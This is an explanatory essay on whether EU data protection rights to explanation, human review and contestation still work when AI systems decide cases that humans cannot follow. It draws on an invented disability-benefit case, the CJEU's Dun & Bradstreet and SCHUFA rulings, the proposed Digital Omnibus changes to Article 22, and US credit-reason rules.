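# Rights to Explanation, Review and Challenge When AI Reasoning Exceeds Human Understanding

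## The rights at issue and the kinds of incomprehensible decision

Banks, employers and public offices use software to make decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan or whether a sick person qualifies for a benefit. The main legal check on this practice in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which EU lawmakers adopted in 2016 and which took effect in 2018. It gives the person a decision is about (the affected person) rights against the organization that uses the system (the deployer). Lawmakers wrote those rights with fairly simple systems in mind. AI systems can now work through an entire case file and reach a conclusion that nobody can easily retrace, and on some matters they make fewer mistakes than the people who would check them. It is unclear how much these rights can still help people affected by such systems.

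Four protections are at issue. Notice means the deployer tells people that software decided their case. Explanation means an account of how or why the decision came out as it did. Human review means a person with authority to change the decision examines it again. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong or unlawful to have it reversed.

In practice, the four rights depend on each other. Someone who does not know that software decided her case is unlikely to ask how it works, and without reasons for the decision she would mostly be guessing at what to challenge. The legal scholars Custers and Heijne (2022) accordingly call the GDPR's right of access essential to using the other rights. But one protection can exist without another. An office can reverse a decision that it never managed to explain, or give a long explanation when nobody there has the power to change the outcome.

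### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a chronic illness claims disability benefit. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) processes the 600 pages of medical records in her file and outputs a refusal. The department sends out the refusal, though no official has read the file.

The model is also, on average, more accurate than the department's doctors. Suppose that panels of specialists re-examine a sample of claimants in person and find that the model is wrong about 5 claims in 100 and the doctors about 12. (These numbers, like the claimant, are invented.) The model is then a superior system for this task, meaning that its judgments are more accurate than those of the people available to review them. But if the department decides 200,000 claims a year, the model still gets about 10,000 of them wrong, and the claimant cannot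 tell from its average accuracy whether hers is one of them.

### The text of the GDPR

The relevant articles are in the regulation's third chapter, *Rights of the data subject*. "Data subject" is the GDPR's term for the affected person. Articles 13 and 14 require the deployer to provide information without being asked. Article 13 applies when the deployer collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere, such as hospital records. Article 15 lets the person request information. All three use the same wording to require the deployer to disclose the existence of automated decision-making and, at least where Article 22 covers it, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Under Article 12, this information must be intelligible and in plain language, and the deployer has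 one month to respond to a request, or three if the request is complex. Lawyers dispute how much explanation this wording requires.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, reads this as a prohibition in principle that protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. The second paragraph makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

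The third paragraph of Article 22 contains its best-known safeguards. When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the deployer must provide at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must itself set out "suitable measures", but Article 22 does not specify what they are. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* therefore says that these measures "may include" human intervention. A benefits department would probably rely on such a law, so the claimant in the invented case would have to look for a right to human review in the national statute or in the ordinary rules on benefit appeals. The fourth paragraph gives her some protection because her file consists of health data. A deployer may base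 an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and safeguards must be in place either way.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasons that precede the articles, but not in Article 22. The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. It lists safeguards that should apply "in any case": specific information, human intervention, a chance to express one's view, an explanation of the decision reached, and the right to challenge it. On its wording, this would cover the benefit claimant too. But recitals guide the reading of the articles and create no obligations of their own, so the GDPR's plainest statement of a right to explanation is not binding.

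Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and its main remedy is to involve a person. This limit assumes that if an official has already weighed the matter, the affected person already has that remedy, which is true only if the official really weighed it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) writes that many of the risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. Officials may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems infallible or because following it reduces their own responsibility, and they may lack the time or skill to do anything else. If a department doctor had countersigned the refusal after two minutes with the 600 pages, the department could argue that Article 22 no longer applied, although the Court of Justice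 of the EU has since extended the article to some credit scores on which a lender relies heavily.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament must wait until its members agree on their own position. The 2016 text remains in force for now. Britain has already changed its law. It now requires notice, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way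 to contest the outcome for all significant automated decisions, whatever their legal basis, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*.

### Contestation and recourse

Researchers and deployers often offer affected people recourse, which resembles contestation but is quite different. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that the same system decides differently next time, as when a bank tells a refused applicant to pay off a credit card and apply again in six months. An applicant who takes this advice accepts that the refusal was correct, or at least stops arguing about it. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong when the deployer made it.

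Recourse and contestation require different information. A person seeking recourse needs to know only how the output changes with the inputs, not whether it should change that way. To contest a decision, a person needs a standard that it violated. The benefit claimant might show that the file contains another patient's scan, that the department applied last year's rules, or that the records do not support the conclusion. A successful challenge reverses the refusal, usually with payments back to the original date, whereas recourse leads at best to a new decision that applies from then on.

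Recourse suits credit reasonably well, since people can change their debts, but it suits disability badly. It may be worth the claimant getting a fuller report from a specialist, but otherwise the outcome would change only if she became more ill. Article 22 gives a right to "contest" a decision, and a deployer that responds to a challenge with advice for the next application has not honoured that right.

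### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the condition in which people cannot know why a system produced its output. It is relative to the person, so the same refusal can be opaque to the claimant and clear to an engineer. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys that reflects this. Under that definition, a process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know every element of the process that bears on knowledge of the result.

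Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy. The deployer or its supplier could disclose how the system works but declines to, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the rules. The second is lack of technical training. A claimant without it would not understand the system even if the department gave her its entire source code. The third is the complexity of machine learning at scale, which trained people cannot follow either. A large neural network computes its output from billions of numerical weights that no person chose individually. An engineer with full access can record every multiplication and still be unable to tell the claimant why the system reached its decision.

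Different causes of opacity need different remedies. A court can order disclosure, and an expert can help someone who lacks training, but neither does much about complexity. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* concludes, as it says Burrell does, that policy should attend to the source of the opacity in each case.

Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to a knower if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. This is also relative to the knower, since another machine might be able to survey a process that no human could survey in a lifetime. Whether frontier models are essentially opaque to people, or only opaque so far, is an open question. Researchers do recover partial accounts of what happens inside them.

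Müller classifies opacity differently. He calls it "shallow" when the institution could find out the reasons but tells the customer only that the system has decided, and "standard" when the experts do not know the reasons either. (His "deep" opacity concerns what a body of data might one day reveal about people, which is a problem for privacy more than for the review of decisions.) His more useful point here is that people who ask why want a justification in terms of reasons, and a causal explanation will not satisfy them. A complete record of the arithmetic behind the refusal would explain what caused it without justifying it.

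Doctors' reasoning is opaque too. No doctor can report what happened in her brain when she judged a patient fit for work, and Müller himself finds human powers of explanation "not too impressive". United Nations University grants that opacity has always been part of government, but replies that people can question a flawed human judgment, appeal it and, with persistence, overturn it. These safeguards come more from the institutions around the doctor than from the doctor, and legislators can also create a right to appeal a model's output. The harder problem is finding someone competent to hear that appeal.

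### Complexity and superiority

A network trained to reproduce an office's past decisions may be impossible to understand and still decide no better than the clerks it imitates. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its old admission files as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff apparently had before it. Whether or not anyone could understand the program, there was no reason to think its decisions were better than those it copied.

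In the less familiar reverse case, people can follow a procedure but can't easily judge whether it is right. Imagine a published formula that takes forty medical measurements and multiplies each by a weight that statisticians fitted to two million past claims. A clerk with a calculator can reproduce any score, but she has no idea whether 0.37 is the right weight for a certain lung reading. If the formula outperforms the department's doctors, they can't judge the weight well either, except by checking the formula's past results.

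Writers often conflate a system's complexity with its superiority to people. For example, Müller cites Henry Kissinger's worry about democratic government, which concerns a supposedly superior system that cannot explain its decisions. The distinction matters because better tools for looking inside models could reduce the complexity problem without reducing the superiority problem.

A system is superior only on a given matter and compared with given reviewers. The model in the invented case may be better than the doctors at estimating how far an illness limits a person, but no better than a careful clerk at noticing that forty pages belong to someone else. Showing superiority also requires an independent way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which the specialist panels provide in the example. Where the law asks for a value judgment, such as whether a hardship is reasonable to bear, there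 may be no such check, and then nobody can show that the system is superior.

Secrecy directly threatens notice and explanation, and through them contestation, because a person cannot challenge what the deployer hides. Lack of training does not affect notice, but a person without training cannot use the explanation she receives and may miss a good ground of challenge. A trained reviewer can still review the decision. Complexity undermines explanation itself. It also weakens human review, because the reviewer can redo the case but cannot check the system's reasons, and it steers contestation towards what remains visible, chiefly the input data, the procedure and the result. Superiority does not affect notice and need not affect explanation. It undermines human review, because a reviewer who overrules the system on the medical question will more often be wrong than right unless there is some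 further sign of error. It also undermines contestation wherever the person who hears the challenge is less accurate than the system. The claimant with the 600-page file faces both complexity and superiority, even if the department hides nothing and an expert helps her.

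## What explanations are for, and the argument that the rights will fail

An explanation of a decision can serve at least five purposes. The benefit claimant in the invented case may want to find an error, such as a scan that belongs to another patient. She may also want to plan what to do next, such as which evidence to send with a new claim. Her lawyer may want to check that the decision was legal, meaning that the department applied the right rules to evidence it was allowed to use. Explanations also discipline officials, who have a motive to find good reasons when they expect to defend them in public. Finally, giving reasons shows the claimant respect by treating her as someone who can understand a decision about her life and answer it.

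European lawmakers did not choose among these purposes. They wanted people to be able to contest decisions, but Metikoš and van Domselaar point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) that the recitals of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act don't explain why contestation matters. Theories of procedural justice suggest that it matters because challenges correct errors, and because the chance to make one respects a person's dignity even if the outcome stays the same. The purpose affects what counts as a good enough explanation. A rough approximation of how the model works may be enough for someone planning to reapply, but a lawyer looking for an unlawful ground needs to know what the model actually relied on.

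### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

Much of the recent philosophical debate responds to *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022). Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that everyone affected could reasonably accept. She uses four premises to argue that a right to explanation meets these conditions.

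The first is that people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" in hierarchical institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as welfare offices. Informed self-advocacy covers having a say in the rules, getting mistakes and unfairness put right, and adapting one's behaviour to the rules to reach one's goals.

Vredenburgh's second premise is that opacity threatens this interest. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to score its teachers and used the scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. She thinks an ordinary bureaucracy can be opaque in much the same way.

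The third premise is that explanations protect self-advocacy better than other information does, including evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm's case seems to be a counterexample. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs that required personality tests. Nobody explained the rejections, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", and on that evidence his father filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and most applicants don't have a father who is. A layperson who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know the employer's reasons before she can see what is wrong with them.

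Vredenburgh's last premise is that the cost is tolerable, but simple explanations may leave out what matters, accurate ones may be useless to most people, and tailoring an explanation to each person would be too expensive. She proposes that deployers describe the rules and the reasons for them at a high level, and give general information about what tends to bring about the outcome people want. They must also provide free experts and advocates to help people use this information. When Indiana piloted automated welfare decisions, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing.

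Critics have mostly argued that a right to explanation is unnecessary or too burdensome. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that deployers can supply the explanations people need. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that her short loan history made the difference. To judge whether that is fair, she would need to know why loan history counts, since it may indicate responsible borrowing or merely correlate with wealth. But it is unclear whether an automated system has such reasons, and Taylor recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead.

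Explanations that serve self-advocacy must track the truth and be open to independent checking. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in fields where people have to discover what makes a decision good and can't set the criteria beforehand. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation by itself, though legality, fairness and trust can still justify some duties to explain.

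Vredenburgh accepts that some processes can be explained only abstractly and somewhat inaccurately. But when the stakes are high and the decision concerns harms or entitlements, her view rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. In the claimant's case, the department would apparently have to give up its model. At the invented error rates, it would then make 24,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 10,000, and a defender of the right would have to justify this to the extra 14,000 people. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the general form of this objection the "Better Decision Argument", which holds that people have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

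### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues for requiring explanations because deployers hold power over other people, a reason that doesn't depend on what one claimant can do with an explanation. That power is normally permissible only if it serves justified goals, follows proper procedures and rests on authorisation from the community. Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which citizens must be able to find out whether the deployer meets the conditions on procedure and authority. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record. None of them can show that they have authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

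On Lazar's account, deployers owe explanations primarily to the political community. They can often explain the decision system as a whole instead of each decision, and they need only be able to give an explanation when asked. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow it. This makes the duty easier to fulfil with a complex model but offers the claimant less, because a good public report could meet this standard without telling her why the department refused her.

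Lazar also answers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. Patients sensibly prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, but he attributes this to special features of medicine. Trials measure the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The department in the example has measured results from its specialist panels, but it saves money whenever it refuses a claim, so its interests may not match the claimant's.

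The philosopher John Danaher had raised a similar worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argues that algocracy, or government by algorithm, can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even while improving them, because it gives people less opportunity to take part in and understand them. He is pessimistic about the remedies, because resisting the algorithms would mean giving up their benefits, and he doubts that people can adapt enough to keep a real part in decisions.

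### The scaling argument

Danaher's worry can be turned into an argument against the rights themselves:

1. The rights to explanation, review and challenge work only if someone on the human side can assess the reasons for a decision.
2. Sufficiently capable systems will decide for reasons that no human can assess.
3. Therefore, for decisions by such systems, the rights will become formalities.

If the conclusion is right, the claimant will still get her letter and her appeal hearing, but neither will give her a real chance to correct a mistake.

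Legal scholars have defended versions of the first premise. In 2021, Kaminski and Urban, whom Metikoš and van Domselaar quote, called contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor." The second premise is close to a working assumption of research on scalable oversight, the part of AI safety that studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that superhuman models will behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably. They also hold something like the first premise, but about training rather than legal rights. They argue that the usual methods of making models behave well depend on people being able to judge what the models do.

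Many researchers on scalable oversight try to help people judge what they couldn't judge alone, for instance by having AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Researchers in this field don't generally conclude that supervision is hopeless. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it.

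That experiment shows that the second premise is ambiguous. "No human can assess" might mean that nobody can do so unaided, or that nobody can do so even with the best available help. The safety literature mostly supports the first reading, but the argument depends on the second.

### Human opacity and ordinary mistakes

Zerilli and colleagues complained in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a double standard, since human reasoning is opaque too and people often construct reasons for their decisions afterwards. Yet rights to reasons and appeal do some good against human officials, so their value can't depend on access to the decision-maker's inner workings. In a separate paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that incomplete explanations are often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified. Lazar is less gloomy about human reasoning but reaches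 a compatible position. An institution can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it offered and whether it treated like cases alike, and none of this requires access to anyone's private motives.

This is a good answer when the problem is the system's complexity, but a weaker one when the system is better than human experts. A reviewer can usually tell whether a doctor's stated reason is sensible, because the two have similar training. But if the model outperforms every doctor the department can find, a reason that seems odd to all of them may still be correct.

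A duty to give reasons also affects human and machine decisions differently. In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) observe that the duty improves human decisions through social pressure, which does not affect a model. But the department's managers, who choose the model and can stop using it, do feel that pressure. The duty can therefore still improve automated decisions if the law places it on those managers.

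Another reply is that most of the harm comes from bad data, secrecy and bad rules, which people can still check. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system averaged welfare recipients' yearly income across the whole year and sent debt notices to those who appeared to have earned too much. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, when he claimed benefits. The system would treat him as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, so he would appear to owe money. People can see this mistake without understanding a neural network. According to Vredenburgh, public awareness campaigns about the method allowed people to correct mistaken debts without learning the details of their own cases.

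But one scandal can't justify the word "most". Robodebt used a simple rule, and faults in simple rules are easier to find. If a frontier model misjudges the combined effect of three illnesses, perhaps nobody will notice the error, so it won't be counted. The reply therefore gives good reason to think that the rights will keep some of their use, but it doesn't show how much.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, would avoid the problem by changing the system's role. He argues that deployers must be able to explain the final decision, which an official can do while using an opaque system for support. He would avoid uses in which the system largely replaces the decision-maker and people merely check its output. He adds that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people often rely on it too much or too little.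 His approach would keep the official's reasons open to assessment, but if she may act only on reasons she can state herself, she will sometimes have to set aside a correct output that she cannot justify.

### Explanation as power

A duty to explain also gives the affected person some power over the deployer, which must answer her and may have to reopen the case, even if she can't follow the answer. One can therefore argue that explanation isn't mainly about understanding. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) takes a related position, treating contestability as a stronger aim than transparency or explanation.

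Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warn that explanations can also work against the people who receive them. They conclude that the software tools that generate explanations do little to help those people or improve decisions, but are very good at strengthening the deciding system's authority. A fluent explanation might persuade a claimant to drop a justified appeal.

If the purpose of explanation is to give people power, then the first premise of the scaling argument is too strong, because a right can change what a deployer does even when nobody can assess the system's reasons. But power alone is not enough to correct errors well, because a challenge also needs some sign that the particular decision was wrong. If every claimant could have a refusal reversed on demand, the department would pay people it had rightly refused as well as those it had wrongly refused.

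### A test for substitutes

How far the first premise holds depends on the purpose of the explanation. For each purpose, the table shows what a substitute for a full explanation would have to provide, and whether that requires someone to assess the system's own reasons.

| Purpose | What a substitute must provide | Must someone assess the system's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | A sign that this decision was wrong | No for wrong data; yes for a misjudgment, unless someone can reliably decide the case afresh |
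| Planning conduct | Reliable information on which changes would alter the result | No |
| Checking legality | Proof of the rules and evidence behind the decision | No for a published rule; yes if the model may have relied on a forbidden ground |
| Disciplining the deployer | Someone able to make bad decisions costly for it | No, if someone can measure the results |
| Showing respect | A reply to the person's own arguments | Probably, since the reply has to give reasons she can understand |

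The test for each substitute is which of these purposes it serves, and whether it serves them for the affected person or only for the public. Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes serves discipline well. Published error rates would put pressure on the department, and a breakdown by group could reveal unlawful discrimination. But the claimant could not learn from these figures whether her own refusal was a mistake.

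## What data protection law requires a decision-maker to explain

Lawyers disagreed for eight years about whether the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" creates a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2025 that it does, but the system in that case was far simpler than the one in the benefit claimant's case.

### The dispute of 2017

The dispute began with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), an article on the GDPR by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, including which factors it uses and how much each counts, and explaining why it reached a specific decision about one person. A deployer can explain how the system works before it makes any decisions, but can explain a specific decision only after it has been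 made.

Wachter and her co-authors argued that the GDPR requires only the general description. Under Articles 13 and 14, deployers provide the information around the time they collect the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. People can ask later under Article 15, but it uses the same phrase as the earlier articles, "envisaged consequences", which suggests the future. Wachter and her co-authors also relied on the drafting history, since the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but it ended up only in recital 71. They concluded that the GDPR contains a more modest "right to be informed".

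Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the affected person, who usually has no technical training, and must at least allow her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can neatly separate the system from the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a full description of the model together with the person's own data accounts for her result. This works well for a points-based score that she can add up herself, but it is true only in principle for a large neural network, because nobody could use the description.

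The difference mattered a good deal to someone like the benefit claimant. Under the first reading, the department could send every claimant the same leaflet about its model, but under the second it would have to tell her something she could use to dispute her own refusal.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

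CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more. It had already given her a score and stated that it had applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. Its decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough.

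CK then sued the city. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

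A check was justified because, according to the Vienna court, the score the company disclosed showed CK to have very good credit, while the assessment used for the phone contract treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company's explanation was easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

### The ruling on explanations

The Vienna court asked what makes information "meaningful". The Court of Justice of the European Union compared the language versions of the GDPR. The French word refers mainly to usefulness, the Spanish and Polish words refer mainly to importance, and the English and German words can also refer to intelligibility. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", it drew on the Czech and Polish words, which translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the wording covers all relevant information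 about the procedure and principles by which a deployer uses personal data to reach a result automatically.

The Court's argument from purpose, in paragraphs 55 to 58, is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) provides, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It thereby rejected the claim that a general description of the system is always enough. The Court also cited recital 71, which helped to establish the right although it could not create one by itself.

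Under paragraphs 59 to 61, a deployer can't satisfy the duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough on its own. The deployer must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data the system used, however complex the operations are.

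In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This would not tell her whether time at an address is a fair basis for refusing a phone contract.

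The ruling is less clear about how anyone can check an explanation. The Vienna court asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation, and warned that deployers could otherwise supply false information. The Court replied that she can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access, and that the company must explain any difference between the score it disclosed and the one actually used. It did not require the company to give her the expert's list of other people's scores. In a second ruling, the Court held that a deployer claiming secrecy must show the protected information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

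The ruling also helps the benefit claimant, whose refusal is probably based on a national law and so falls outside the safeguards guaranteed by Article 22(3). The Court stated its conclusion for automated decision-making "within the meaning of Article 22(1)" and did not exclude decisions based on national law. She should therefore have a right to an explanation, even if her right to human review has to come from somewhere other than Article 22(3). National law can restrict the right of access, but only if the restriction is proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights.

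### When the true procedure is not intelligible

An explanation must be intelligible and must describe the procedure and principles the deployer actually applied. These requirements seem compatible in CK's case, since the expert could list the factors and values behind her score, and someone could then put them into plain words. A frontier model may not have such a list. A full record of its calculations would be unintelligible, and the department could not show that a clear summary matches what the model did.

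The department could keep its explanation short and true by describing its procedure. It could tell the claimant which documents it gave the model, what legal test it told the model to apply, and what it did with the output. The department can vouch for all of this, and the claimant could use it to find out that the department had applied last year's rules or left out a specialist's report. But the letter would not show whether the model had misjudged how her three illnesses combine. Learning "which data" the model used would also be of little help if the answer is all 600 pages.

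Alternatively, the department could fit a simple rule to the model's past decisions and use that rule to explain the refusal. If the rule matches the model's result in 95 out of 100 cases, it can't explain the model's decision in the other 5. Even where the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. The letter would be intelligible, but the words "actually applied" seem to exclude such an explanation unless the department describes it as an approximation and also provides a more accurate one.

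On the strictest reading, a department that can't meet both requirements may not let the model decide alone. Paragraph 61 supports this reading, because the Court did not accept complexity as an excuse and made no exception for deployers who do not understand their own systems. The strict reading would also stop deployers from escaping the duty by choosing a more opaque model. But the Court asked for fairly little in paragraphs 61 and 62, so a court that wanted to keep an accurate model in use could accept a list of the data and a few statements about what would have changed the result.

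The strict reading better fits the ruling's stated purpose, which is for the claimant to understand the reasons for the refusal before she contests it. But it is uncertain whether national courts will adopt that reading. The Court did not have to decide what happens when nobody can state the principles that a system applied.

### SCHUFA and decisions that rely on a score

Companies could easily avoid the right to an explanation if it didn't apply when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. The Court had dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but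 kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was also worried that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person could not get the explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally would not have the information to provide it.

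The test depends on what people do with a score, so it can be met even when a human formally takes the final step. But the Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on the score. A lender that refuses 99 out of 100 applicants with low scores presumably meets the test, while one that refuses 60 may not. The ruling can also leave the explanation incomplete, because an agency can explain how it arrived at a score of 61, but only the lender may know that it turns down everyone below 65.

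It is also uncertain whether the test applies within a single organization. When a department doctor countersigns the model's refusal after two minutes, no third party receives a score, so the department could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. The claimant could answer that the doctor drew strongly on the model's output, and that accepting a signature as enough would leave the same gap in protection. Her argument seems stronger, since the Court read "decision" broadly to prevent this kind of avoidance.

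A system that is more accurate than officials is especially likely to meet the test, because it makes sense for them to rely strongly on it. To avoid Article 22, a department would have to show that its doctors exercise real judgment of their own, even where that judgment makes decisions worse.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amended article would state that deployers may make solely automated decisions on any of the three existing grounds. It would also widen the contract ground, so that a deployer could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, an applicant can object that a bank with plenty of loan officers doesn't need to automate its refusals.

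This change would make automated decisions easier to justify, but the explanation right would probably survive it, because that right comes from Article 15.

According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the early Council draft without this change was a draft of the first compromise text. The presidency circulated that text, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), in February. A deletion at that stage was not final. For example, according to the European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the presidency moved a different clause, on processing personal data for AI, from the articles to a recital in May. The next presidency restored it to the articles in September.

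The Council nearly settled its position in June. By then the presidency had presented five compromise texts, and the draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contained amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the industry association AAVIT, a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time, and the Council took the item off its agenda.

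The governments agreed on a mandate on 21 October 2026. Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22 among the amendments. This suggests that the mandate keeps the deletion, although short summaries can leave out an amendment. The mandate also affects requests for explanations, because the Council of the EU wants deployers to be able to treat a request for access as excessive if they can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This should not affect a claimant who asks once why the department refused her.

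Parliament has not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Two of its committees published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that this draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier one. Parliament, the Council and the Commission will negotiate the final wording, which could differ from all of these texts.

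### Specific reasons in American law

American credit law is narrower and much older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards. The duty applies whether or not the decision was "solely" automated.

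The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can find the reasons behind a credit score. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. In an invented example with a pass mark of 200, an applicant scores 185 and those who just passed average 205:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
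|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| Existing debt | 35 | 60 | −25 |
| Time at address | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Income | 80 | 65 | +15 |

Existing debt is the main reason for the refusal because she falls furthest below the others on it. This method works because each factor has its own points. In a complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income and many other factors, and different ways of dividing the result among them can produce different principal reasons.

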